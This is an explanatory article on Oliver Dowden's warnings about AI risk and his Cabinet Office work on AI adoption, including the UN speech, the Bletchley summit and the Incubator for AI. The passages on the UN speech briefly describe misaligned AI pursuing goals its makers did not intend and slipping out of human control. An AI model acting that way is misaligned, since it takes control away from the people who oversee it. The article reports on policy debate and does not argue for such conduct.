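# Oliver Dowden on AI risk and the use of AI in government, 2023–2024

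## Dowden's office and his first statements on AI

Sir Oliver Dowden is a Conservative politician who was Deputy Prime Minister of the United Kingdom under Rishi Sunak from April 2023 to July 2024. He has been the Member of Parliament for Hertsmere, north of London, since 2015. As Deputy Prime Minister he ran the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, coordinates the other departments and manages the civil service. In that role he warned about artificial intelligence as a danger to national security and promoted it as a way to speed up government work. Another department was responsible for writing the rules for AI companies.

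### His posts and what they let him do

According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP*, Dowden became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster on 25 October 2022, Secretary of State in the Cabinet Office on 9 February 2023 and Deputy Prime Minister on 21 April 2023. He held all three posts until 5 July 2024, the day after the Conservatives lost the general election. He already had experience in technology policy, having led the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in 2020 and 2021 and announced the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G network.

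The medieval title of Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster gave Dowden no power over AI. Its holder nominally looks after an estate that belongs to the monarch, and prime ministers use it to give a Cabinet seat to someone without a traditional department. The more senior title of Deputy Prime Minister gave him no power over AI in law either. Free Malaysia Today's *Oliver Dowden named new UK deputy PM* (2023) described the post under his predecessor, Dominic Raab, as having no formal powers and involving standing in when the Prime Minister was away or incapacitated. But the post gave Dowden an audience. He took Prime Minister's Questions in Sunak's place five times, and in September 2023 he gave Britain's speech to the UN General Assembly, on AI.

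Dowden's legal powers came from his title of Secretary of State in the Cabinet Office. Many Acts of Parliament give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming which one, so any minister of that rank can use them. The most important of these Acts for AI was the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government block a takeover on security grounds or attach conditions to it. The official list of his duties, *Deputy Prime Minister*, includes that Act. Certain kinds of AI are among the 17 sensitive areas in which a buyer must notify the government in advance, so Dowden could stop a foreign company from acquiring a British AI firm. He had no comparable power to tell a developer how to test a model before releasing it.

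The list of Dowden's duties does not mention AI. He dealt with it through his responsibility for national security, cyber security, and "civil contingencies and resilience", meaning the state's preparation for emergencies. His department's management of the civil service also involved him in AI, though he worked partly through others there. The list of duties for the *Minister for the Cabinet Office* shows that civil service reform, the efficiency programme and controls on spending belonged to a second minister in the same department. Other departments had their own ministers and budgets. In November 2023, shortly after setting up a team of engineers called the Incubator for AI, Dowden told the Commons that the Cabinet Office would use its "convening power" to spread AI across government. The phrase described his position accurately, since he could bring colleagues together and press them.

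### Who made AI policy

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023, was responsible for AI in the wider economy. Sunak also handled some AI matters himself, especially frontier AI, British ministers' term for the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

| Who | Post | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime Minister | Overall direction; called the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
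| Michelle Donelan; Chloe Smith during her leave, April to July 2023 | Secretary of State, DSIT | Regulation of AI in the economy |
| Viscount Camrose | Junior minister, DSIT | AI and intellectual property |
| Ian Hogarth, a technology investor | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce | Government testing of advanced models |
| Matt Clifford, a technology investor | Sunak's representative for the summit | Negotiations with governments and companies |
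| Oliver Dowden | Deputy Prime Minister, Cabinet Office | Resilience, cyber security, AI inside government |
| Jeremy Quin; John Glen from November 2023 | Minister for the Cabinet Office | Civil service reform and efficiency |
| Alex Burghart | Junior minister, Cabinet Office | Digital government, including AI |

The parliamentary record supports this division. *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official Commons record, shows Smith answering as minister on AI in May. Donelan reported to MPs on the Bletchley summit (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023), although Dowden had attended it and defended the invitation to China. A month later Donelan again spoke for the government when she gave evidence to MPs on the governance of AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

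This arrangement put the regulation of AI in one department and its spread through the civil service in another. It lasted in that form only until the change of government, and a later Labour government changed it much more. In July 2026 ministers disbanded DSIT, which Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported was the subject of an urgent question in the Lords. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a single AI Taskforce responsible for both the government's AI strategy and adoption across the public sector, a combination of responsibilities Dowden never had. The AI Security Institute, the descendant of Hogarth's taskforce, also moved to the centre of government, and the AI minister began to attend Cabinet.

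### The argument about AI in 2023

DSIT published its white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines or data protection, would apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own fields. The argument was that a medicines regulator understands a diagnostic tool better than a general AI office would, and that early legislation might fix the wrong rules in place. General-purpose models were difficult to regulate this way because they are used in thousands of products and do not fall squarely under any of those regulators. To address this partly, the white paper proposed a central function inside government to monitor risks across the whole field. Labour kept the basic approach for some time after it took office. In Parallel Parliament's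 *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that most AI systems should face regulation "at the point of use".

Public debate had meanwhile shifted to the models themselves. A week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The major laboratories carried on. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A peer later quoted its main clause in a Lords speech on superintelligence, carried by Westminster Brief: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." By the summer, ministers had a policy designed for particular uses of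 AI, while some of the people building the most advanced systems were warning of human extinction.

### The August 2023 interview

Dowden made his first extended public remarks on AI as Deputy Prime Minister in an interview with The Times in August 2023. STV News' *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'* gave a full account of the interview, and AI News (2023) also reported it. "This is a total revolution that is coming," he told the paper. He expected AI to transform almost every part of life over the coming years, in some cases within months, and called the change faster and "much more extensive" than the Industrial Revolution or the invention of the internal combustion engine.

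Dowden had put AI ahead of the Industrial Revolution in both speed and extent, without offering a measure of either. This was a bolder claim than Sunak made that October in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he predicted a change "as far-reaching" as the Industrial Revolution, electricity or the internet.

He was much calmer about jobs. He accepted that AI would restructure the economy significantly, but likened the change to the arrival of the motor car. He said that Britain had a tight labour market and that the government's task was to help people move between jobs. AI, in his view, should do "the boring bits of jobs" and leave people the interesting ones. These reassurances are hard to reconcile with the headline claim. If AI moves faster than any earlier revolution, workers have less time to retrain than they had before, and a labour shortage in the summer of 2023 offers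 little protection against a change that unfolds over years.

Dowden was most specific about the use of AI in government. He said the Home Office was already using it in processing asylum claims, and that it might also reduce the paperwork in ministers' red boxes, the cases of documents they must read and decide on. He argued that AI was good at drawing together large amounts of information from different places so that somebody could reach a decision. He promised that "Ministers are never going to outsource to AI the making of decisions", but said AI could speed up the work leading up to them.

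Taken literally, the pledge applies only to ministers, and most government decisions never reach them. Officials decide the great majority of asylum claims, for example. A minister who reads a two-page summary instead of a forty-page submission still makes the decision, but whatever produced the summary has already determined which objections the minister sees.

Dowden warned about people misusing AI. "You can shortcut hacking by AI," he said, and terrorists could use it to extend their knowledge of dangerous material. He reasoned that disaffected people already exist and that AI adds to what they can do. Much of the concern behind the extinction statement was instead about systems slipping out of human control. Dowden's argument did not rely on speculation about machines with their own aims, and it fitted his duties, which included cyber security.

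Dowden also said the government should be "careful not to overstate these things" and should proceed on evidence, though the risk was real and ministers had to address it. His own example did not quite meet that standard. The Electoral Commission had just disclosed a data breach, which Dowden called "precisely" the kind of threat ministers had been warning about. But hackers had first entered the Commission's systems in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In the other leak in the news that week, Northern Ireland's police force mistakenly published the details of more than 10,000 officers and staff. Both incidents were good evidence that public bodies looked after data badly, but neither showed that AI was making hackers more dangerous.

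The 2023 warning now has better evidence behind it, at least on hacking. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister told Parliament that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had been "enabled using AI tools", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

### AI in the government's own list of risks

A few days before the interview, Dowden had launched the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the country. In his foreword he wrote that AI brought opportunities "but also a number of risks". Press reports disagreed on how the register treated AI. Digital Watch titled its report *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, listed AI among the chronic risks that the government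 had removed. Tech Monitor reported that AI appeared in the register for the first time.

The confusion comes from how the register works. It covers 89 "acute" risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. For each one, officials imagine a reasonable worst case, estimate the chance of it happening within two years (for attacks) or five (for accidents and natural hazards), and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Chronic risks, which weaken a country over a longer period, get no score. AI appears in a few pages describing examples of chronic risks, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance, but the register does not call it chronic. It describes AI as "another risk being examined", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", such as more disinformation or, if Britain handles the technology badly, a less competitive economy.

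So the government had discussed AI without settling how to classify it, and "officially" is too strong. No one had quantified the risk either, perhaps partly because officials finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The register does score the cyber attacks on infrastructure that Dowden worried about. Averaged as a group, they have a 5 to 25% chance of happening within two years, with moderate impact. The register does not separately score how much AI adds to that chance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded that removing chronic risks from the register made it important to assess them promptly elsewhere, looking 15 to 25 years ahead and including extreme cases.

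Dowden returned to the subject on 4 December 2023, in his *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement* to the Commons. Near the start, he listed "malign AI use-cases" among other threats, including the war in Ukraine and extreme weather. He announced a national academy to train people for emergencies, a public website and £10 million for research on economic risks, none of them specific to AI. He also promised an analysis of chronic risks for the following year. The UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has a chapter on AI, in 2025, after he had left office.

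In the questions that followed, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Risk and Resilience* (2023), Pat McFadden, speaking for Labour, asked how the centre of government could make departments prepare. Dowden replied that each department remained responsible for its own risks and that a new committee of the National Security Council, which he chaired, held them to account. When the Conservative MP Simon Fell raised AI directly, Dowden agreed that it would add to cyber threats and hoped that it could also help reduce them. He said the best single thing the public could do was to install updates on their phones immediately. This advice is modest but sound, because updates fix known flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit, with or without AI.

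Less than two weeks earlier, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, had asked Dowden whether the government should encourage or restrict open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Dowden acknowledged the risks but said there was "a high bar to be met" before ministers would regulate it further, because British companies were building on it. That is hard to reconcile with his August warning, because a disaffected person could download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it. He did not say what evidence would meet the bar.

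After the 2024 election Dowden was shadow Deputy Prime Minister for four months before returning to the back benches. In June 2025 he became an adviser to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm that invests in technology. He was still asking about hacking in May 2026, when he questioned ministers about frontier models that find software vulnerabilities, the government's dealings with the AI company Anthropic, and whether it would amend the cyber security bill then before Parliament. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic before the company deployed its Mythos model, and that the government would keep the bill under review.

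## The UN speech and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak did not attend the UN General Assembly in September 2023, so Dowden gave Britain's speech in New York on the 22nd. After opening remarks on disasters in Morocco and Libya and the war in Ukraine, he devoted the rest of the speech to AI. In his August interview he had mostly worried about AI giving hackers and terrorists better tools, but he now also warned that people might lose control of AI itself.

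### The argument of the speech

In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), Dowden argued that nobody could stop AI from advancing, because companies and countries were racing to push the technology as far and as fast as they could. Some experts had asked for a pause that spring, and he answered, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." He said the companies' stated aim was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every possible way, and that some of the people building it thought it was only a few years away. He praised the companies' voluntary safety commitments but did not expect them to be enough in a race.

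He then said that the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define the three terms, but misuse usually means deliberate harm by a person, as with the teenagers he mentioned who hack bank accounts. Misadventure is an accident, as when a hospital relies on a system that recommends the wrong dose. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues, perhaps very competently, a goal its makers did not intend, which is the source of the fear of losing control. Dowden added that AI's creators could neither explain why their models behaved as they did nor predict what they would do, which makes all of these dangers harder to test for.

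Governments had usually regulated new technologies after the fact. Dowden concluded that they had to develop the rules for AI alongside the technology, and he warned that "global regulation is falling behind current advances". During the same trip, he told the Financial Times that governments had been too slow with social media, adding, "We cannot do it after the event with AI".

The weak point in Dowden's argument is that he took the race as proof that a pause was impossible, but then relied on the same competitors to agree on guardrails. One possible answer is that testing delays a company by a few months, while a pause could make it lose its position, and that a government can inspect one company without waiting for the rest. This answer works for light rules, but less well for any rule strict enough to keep a profitable model off the market, because the company would then lose much of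 what it would have lost in a pause.

Dowden was equally confident about the benefits, and one of his predictions has already come true. He expected frontier AI to answer at least some questions of the order of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, "in our lifetimes". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as one of the seven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps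 were valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. Dowden also said that AI could improve "or even" solve every challenge before the Assembly, a claim too vague to check.

### What he asked for

Dowden wanted governments to adopt "a new form of multilateralism", because technology companies and other non-state actors often had "country-sized influence" over AI. Countries would have to work with companies and researchers as well as with one another. He thought annual meetings would be too infrequent because breakthroughs were happening daily.

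Dowden also wanted outsiders to test the models, saying that "tech companies must not mark their own homework." Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million of government money, was learning to do this through red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Dowden said the taskforce had brought together the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He hoped it would become permanent and offer its services abroad.

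Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a fuller case for outside testing that November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff. Clifford thought this responsible, but said that a private company does not know the most extreme cyber and biological threats as a security service does. He added that OpenAI could delay the release because it had no serious rival at the time, whereas each month spent testing its next model would be a month without sales. This supports what Dowden said about the race and is also a reason to doubt any testing scheme that a company is free to leave.

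### The "expert consensus"

Dowden expected some listeners to dismiss the risks of AI as science fiction. He quoted the one-sentence May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and said that governments would "ignore this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens".

The signatories included the heads of three leading laboratories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, disagreed. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, believed that the focus on an existential threat was misguided and would lead to over-regulation, according to *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023).

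Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the belief in a looming extinction risk was "not a consensus view". He cited Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who argued that supplies of energy and water limit this risk. Martin's main concern was wasted effort. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day.

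The Government Office for Science did not find a consensus either. In a paper of 26 October 2023, quoted in LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), it wrote that many experts considered this a risk of "very low likelihood" with "few plausible routes", but that there was too little evidence to rule it out.

So Dowden was wrong about the consensus, but his argument did not need it. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify precautions, and the scientists' uncertainty was enough to justify the outside testing he wanted. It would not have justified much more drastic measures, but he did not propose any.

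### Regulation that lagged at home

Dowden complained that regulation was lagging, but his government's white paper had proposed no immediate legislation. The European Union was already well advanced with binding rules that are stricter for riskier systems, as Peltz noted in *Britain uses UN speech* (2023), the Associated Press report on Dowden's speech.

Sunak gave the government's answer in his own speech on AI on 26 October. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because a government should understand the risks before legislating. He had a point, since a law drafted that autumn would have had to define dangerous capabilities that hardly anyone knew how to measure, and Parliament is slow to correct its mistakes.

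But Sunak's position is hard to reconcile with what Dowden had told the Financial Times. If ministers wait to understand a risk without deciding how much understanding is enough, they may well end up regulating after the event, which Dowden had said was not an option. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once its understanding of the risks had matured, but set no date.

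### China and the Huawei objection

The government had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". Sunak then decided to invite China, and Dowden had to defend the decision within days of reports that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China," he told the Financial Times. He said he was "totally clear" about the national security implications, and that the differences between the two political systems did not make it wrong to talk. He was still working out what part China would play. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, objected to anything less than a full role.

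On 26 October Dowden confirmed on BBC radio that China had accepted, but said he would wait to see who "actually turns up". His caution was reasonable, since the United States had tightened its controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China nine days earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) raised the possibility that Beijing would withdraw at the last minute.

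Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to cancel China's invitation, citing Dowden's 2020 decision to remove Huawei from the 5G network. In her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she said that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that such concerns had been "a significant factor" in Dowden's decision. She thought they should have decided the guest list too. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) also quotes her as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Other critics of Beijing disagreed, including Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher policy on China but called the invitation "broadly good news".

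The comparison with Huawei is weak. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside Britain's networks for years, and Dowden justified excluding the company to MPs in 2020 by saying that new American sanctions had made its equipment's future security impossible to guarantee. A conference delegation does not have that kind of access. Truss's doubt about China keeping its word is more serious, but the Bletchley Declaration bound nobody to anything specific, so Britain was not relying on Chinese promises for its safety. As Martin pointed out, leaving China out would not have slowed its AI development either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision".

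### What China did at Bletchley

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with the American commerce secretary at the opening session on 1 November. China signed the declaration along with the United States, the EU and more than two dozen other countries. In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as a reference to the chip controls. He told Henshall (2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*) that it would be a mistake to think China and the United States were coming together.

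Clifford told MPs after the summit that China had attended part of the second day, although press reports beforehand had said it would miss that day. Chinese officials joined the ministers' talks and backed an international scientific report on AI safety, to be led by Bengio. They did not attend a separate session, chaired by Sunak, at which like-minded governments and nine leading AI companies agreed on testing models before release.

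Clifford attributed this to jurisdiction, not a quarrel. He said Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so each side could test its own. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell replied that this could change, and it has. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that openly released Chinese models could become widely embedded in the British economy.

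### Dowden's part in the summit

Dowden attended the Bletchley summit. The official record, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), lists him as chair of a roundtable on 2 November about the priorities for international attention on AI up to 2028. The roundtable's published summary is much milder than his speech in New York. It covers the benefits of AI, public trust, skills and the need to involve universities and civil society, but mentions risk only in general terms and does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or regulation falling behind. The summary does not attribute remarks to anyone, so Dowden may have raised these subjects even though they are not among the agreed points.

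He was more definite with reporters. He said there should be a high bar for restricting open-source AI, as he would tell MPs later that month. Wodecki reported that he told Politico he wanted AI to spread to developing countries. On this he was closer to Wu and LeCun than to those who worried most about extinction. Openly released models also pose a problem for the testing he had called for at the UN, because a company can withdraw a chatbot after a bad result, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

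### His remedies by late 2026

The permanent body has done best. The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that it had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. It also gained the "international offer" Dowden had hoped for. The Carnegie Endowment described the institute in 2024 as the blueprint for similar institutes elsewhere, and in November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

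Outsiders now test companies' models, so the companies no longer mark all their own homework, in Dowden's terms. But they can still decide whether to take part. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the Institute still depended on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute sees a model before release or hears about an incident, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

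Dowden had also hoped that testing would build "faith in the system", but the Institute has not been able to provide much of it. At the end of November 2026 it said that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. This is uncomfortable news for ministers, but it supports Dowden's idea because an honest outside examiner should tell them such things.

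The summits became less frequent. Seoul followed Bletchley by six months, Paris came nine months later, in February 2025, and Delhi a year after that. Dowden had said that even an annual gathering would not be enough. The focus also shifted. The Paris meeting was called an "action" summit rather than a safety summit, and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

World leaders were still asking for a global agreement three years after the speech. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was assembling an advisory board on AI the week Dowden spoke. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A week later Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not be sure of controlling. In the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026),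 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its aims include human intervention when AI goes wrong, prompt reporting of incidents, and independent checks on developers, which Dowden had asked for in 2023.

Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. The cyber security bill before Parliament covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, but not the development of AI models.

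Just after the Bletchley summit, Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, told PoliticsHome that the government still had basic questions to answer about its approach. He raised the case of officials finding something dangerous in a model they had tested. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the power to halt a release as one of ten gaps.

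## The Incubator for AI and its hold over departments

Dowden had much more control over how the government used AI than over the companies building it. In November 2023, he announced the Incubator for AI, a small Cabinet Office team that would build AI tools for other departments. He called it "a crack squad", according to Global Government Forum's *AI key to 'transform productivity' of the civil service* (2024). The team had £5 million and up to 30 posts, and would start with welfare fraud, the asylum backlog, health, education and civil service reform.

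The idea behind the Incubator was that departments all do many of the same things, such as reading long documents, answering letters, processing cases and looking for fraud. If each one pays for its own AI tool, the taxpayer buys much the same thing many times over, and the tools may not work together. A central team could build a tool with one department and then offer it to the rest.

The Cabinet Office began hiring that December, and Dowden promoted the posts in a speech to a government conference on data science. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported that the advertised salaries ran from £64,700 to £149,990. Dowden said one of the team's first tasks would be to find out which government systems held data ready for AI and which needed updating. This was a sensible place to start, but the Incubator's engineers could only point out poor records, because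 each department had to find the money to fix its own.

According to *Welcome to the i.AI* (Bew, 2024), Laura Gilbert, who ran data science at 10 Downing Street, led the Incubator's first 30 experts. This gave the team a link to the Prime Minister's office, which was useful because the Incubator had no formal authority over anyone. Dowden had told MPs that he would rely on the Cabinet Office's "convening power", but three months later he tried to add something stronger.

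### The measures in the Imperial College speech

Dowden said in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, given at Imperial College London on 29 February 2024, that the Incubator's 30 staff had already started ten pilots. He said AI could be a "silver bullet" for public services and announced five changes to how government was organised.

The first was to expand the Incubator to 70 people. A handful of engineers can build a prototype, but a tool that thousands of officials depend on needs security checks, maintenance, training and user support. Bew wrote that the 40 extra staff would focus on scaling up the team's products. The expansion largely happened. According to the Incubator's *About us* page, as archived in July 2026, it had about 60 staff, most of them hired from outside the civil service.

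Dowden also said he had agreed with the Treasury to make all funding for government AI projects "contingent on departments collaborating with i.AI", the Incubator's short name. This was potentially the most powerful of the five measures, since a department can decline a Cabinet Office invitation much more easily than it can go without money. He wanted to stop departments investing in systems without considering whether others could use them, and to have someone challenge their costs and timetables.

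There is little sign that the funding condition ever took effect. Two weeks after the speech, the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) did not include control over other departments' spending in its list of the Incubator's responsibilities. Another Cabinet Office unit, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), checked spending on technology. When the next government described its checks on AI spending to MPs in June 2025, it did not mention any duty to work with the Incubator.

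The condition would have been hard to apply in any case. Dowden did not define "collaborating", which could have meant anything from a single meeting to joint development. The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, found 61 government bodies testing or planning AI, with a median of four projects each. That implies at least 150 projects, too many for 70 people to examine closely while also building their own tools.

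Dowden's third measure was to have a minister responsible for AI in every department, so that somebody senior would answer for progress there. The NAO confirmed in March that these ministers were in place. Alex Burghart took the job in the Cabinet Office, and Dowden credited him with most of the work of bringing departments together. But a minister who can arrange meetings and press officials may not be able to hire engineers or replace an old database, and the ministers had only about four months before the election.

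He also called a meeting of the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of ministers, to discuss AI in the public sector, with Donelan as his co-chair. A joint meeting could settle particular disagreements, but it left responsibility for AI divided between the Cabinet Office and DSIT. The NAO found soon afterwards that the two departments still had largely separate committees and reporting lines.

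The last measure was a "Collaboration Charter" with NHS England, the body that ran the health service in England. Under it, the Incubator's experts would help the NHS find and introduce AI tools. The Cabinet Office's influence was weakest outside central government, and the existing committees on digital government had no members from the wider health service, schools or the police. Dowden said only that the Incubator "will sign" the charter, and it is unclear whether it and NHS England ever did. Even if signed, a charter of this kind would not have obliged the NHS to accept any help.

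### £101 million or £110 million

The £5 million from November was only initial funding. The Incubator estimated that it would need £101 million over the five years from 2024–25 to 2028–29, before inflation. However, Ford reported in *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial* that Dowden planned to spend £110 million.

Inflation could explain the difference between £101 million and £110 million. If the Incubator spent the £101 million in equal yearly amounts and prices rose by 3% a year, the total in cash would be about £110 million. But Ford described the £110 million as money for rolling out AI in public services, so it may have included some spending outside the Incubator. The £101 million was also an estimate of what the team needed rather than money the Treasury had promised.

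The plan works out at nearly £290,000 a year for each of the 70 staff. That is almost twice the highest advertised salary, so it must have covered much besides pay, presumably computing and the shared infrastructure that the Incubator was supposed to provide.

### What the National Audit Office found

The NAO published its study on 15 March 2024. In autumn 2023 it had sent a survey to 89 government bodies, including the main departments and most of the larger agencies, and 87 replied. It asked about AI that each body had deployed, was testing or was planning. It excluded simple automation, officials' own use of public chatbots, and features built into ordinary software, such as spam filters.

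| Finding | Share of the 87 bodies |
|---|---|
| Had deployed AI | 37% |
| Were piloting or planning AI | 70% |
| Had an AI strategy | 21% |
| Named difficulty recruiting or keeping people with AI skills as a barrier | 70% |
| Named lack of funding as a barrier | 70% |
| Named lack of demand from senior leaders as a barrier | 15% |

The first two groups overlap, because 29 bodies had deployed some AI and were also working on more. Most bodies using AI had only one or two applications, and the whole of government had 74. Only six bodies used AI to deal directly with the public.

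The survey came too early to test Dowden's programme, since the Incubator had barely begun to recruit. It is more useful as a guide to what departments needed, and it gives his measures mixed support. He was right to hire engineers, but the state had more than 4,000 digital vacancies in October 2022, and 70 people could do little about a shortage that large. Most departments already had ministerial enthusiasm. They most wanted help sharing what they had learned about AI, which 74% called very important and which was formally CDDO's job.

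The NAO's main criticism was that nobody was in overall charge. CDDO, DSIT and the Treasury had begun drafting a strategy for AI in the public sector in 2023. CDDO, DSIT and the Incubator were to carry it out jointly, but the draft did not specify which department would be accountable for the result, or how the government would fund the strategy and measure its success. The draft included a request for departments to produce costed plans by June 2024.

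The auditors also warned that the roles of CDDO, the Incubator and DSIT overlapped. CDDO set the direction for digital government and was supposed to help public bodies adopt AI. The Incubator looked for opportunities to use AI across the public sector and built shared tools, while DSIT wrote guidance on trustworthy AI and led on innovation in public services. Some of the bodies the auditors interviewed did not know where to find a definitive view of the guidance they had to follow.

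The third criticism was that the promised benefits were untested. In autumn 2023 CDDO had analysed how civil servants spend their time and estimated that AI could automate almost a third of their tasks, with gains worth billions. It had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost. In his December speech Dowden had said that such gains were "estimated to be worth billions", without mentioning this limitation.

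In Dowden's defence, the NAO accepted that the work was at an early stage, and waiting for a perfect plan might mean never building anything. Pilots are a cheap way to find out what works, but they only help other departments if somebody collects the results, and the NAO found no system for doing this.

### The government's reply

The NAO's reports usually go to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials and make recommendations that ministers must answer. The committee held its hearing on 30 January 2025, so the formal answer to the NAO came from the Labour government, which had been in power for almost seven months. Labour had by then moved the Incubator, CDDO and the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT.

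Sarah Munby, the most senior official at DSIT, told the Public Accounts Committee that inside the Cabinet Office the three units had no common leader below the head of the department. She said putting them under one chief had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the confusion over accountability. So the NAO had been right about the overlap, which had existed within Dowden's own department as well as between his and Donelan's.

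*Use of AI in Government*, published by the Public Accounts Committee on 26 March 2025, welcomed the merger but said the committee was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. The committee found little evidence of successful adoption at scale, a year after Dowden had promised to scale up pilots as fast as possible. The Incubator's tools could not make up for the lack of money to repair 21 of the government's 72 riskiest old computer systems, or for its failure to fill about half of the digital jobs it advertised in 2024.

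That June, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government accepted all of the committee's recommendations, with target dates between October 2025 and June 2026. Some of them committed it to very little. For example, the committee had asked the Cabinet Office to consider placing a senior digital officer in each department, and the government agreed and said it was "exploring" ways to bring in more expertise. In *Government AI response* (2025), TechMarketView welcomed the promises but thought the government's approach had changed little.

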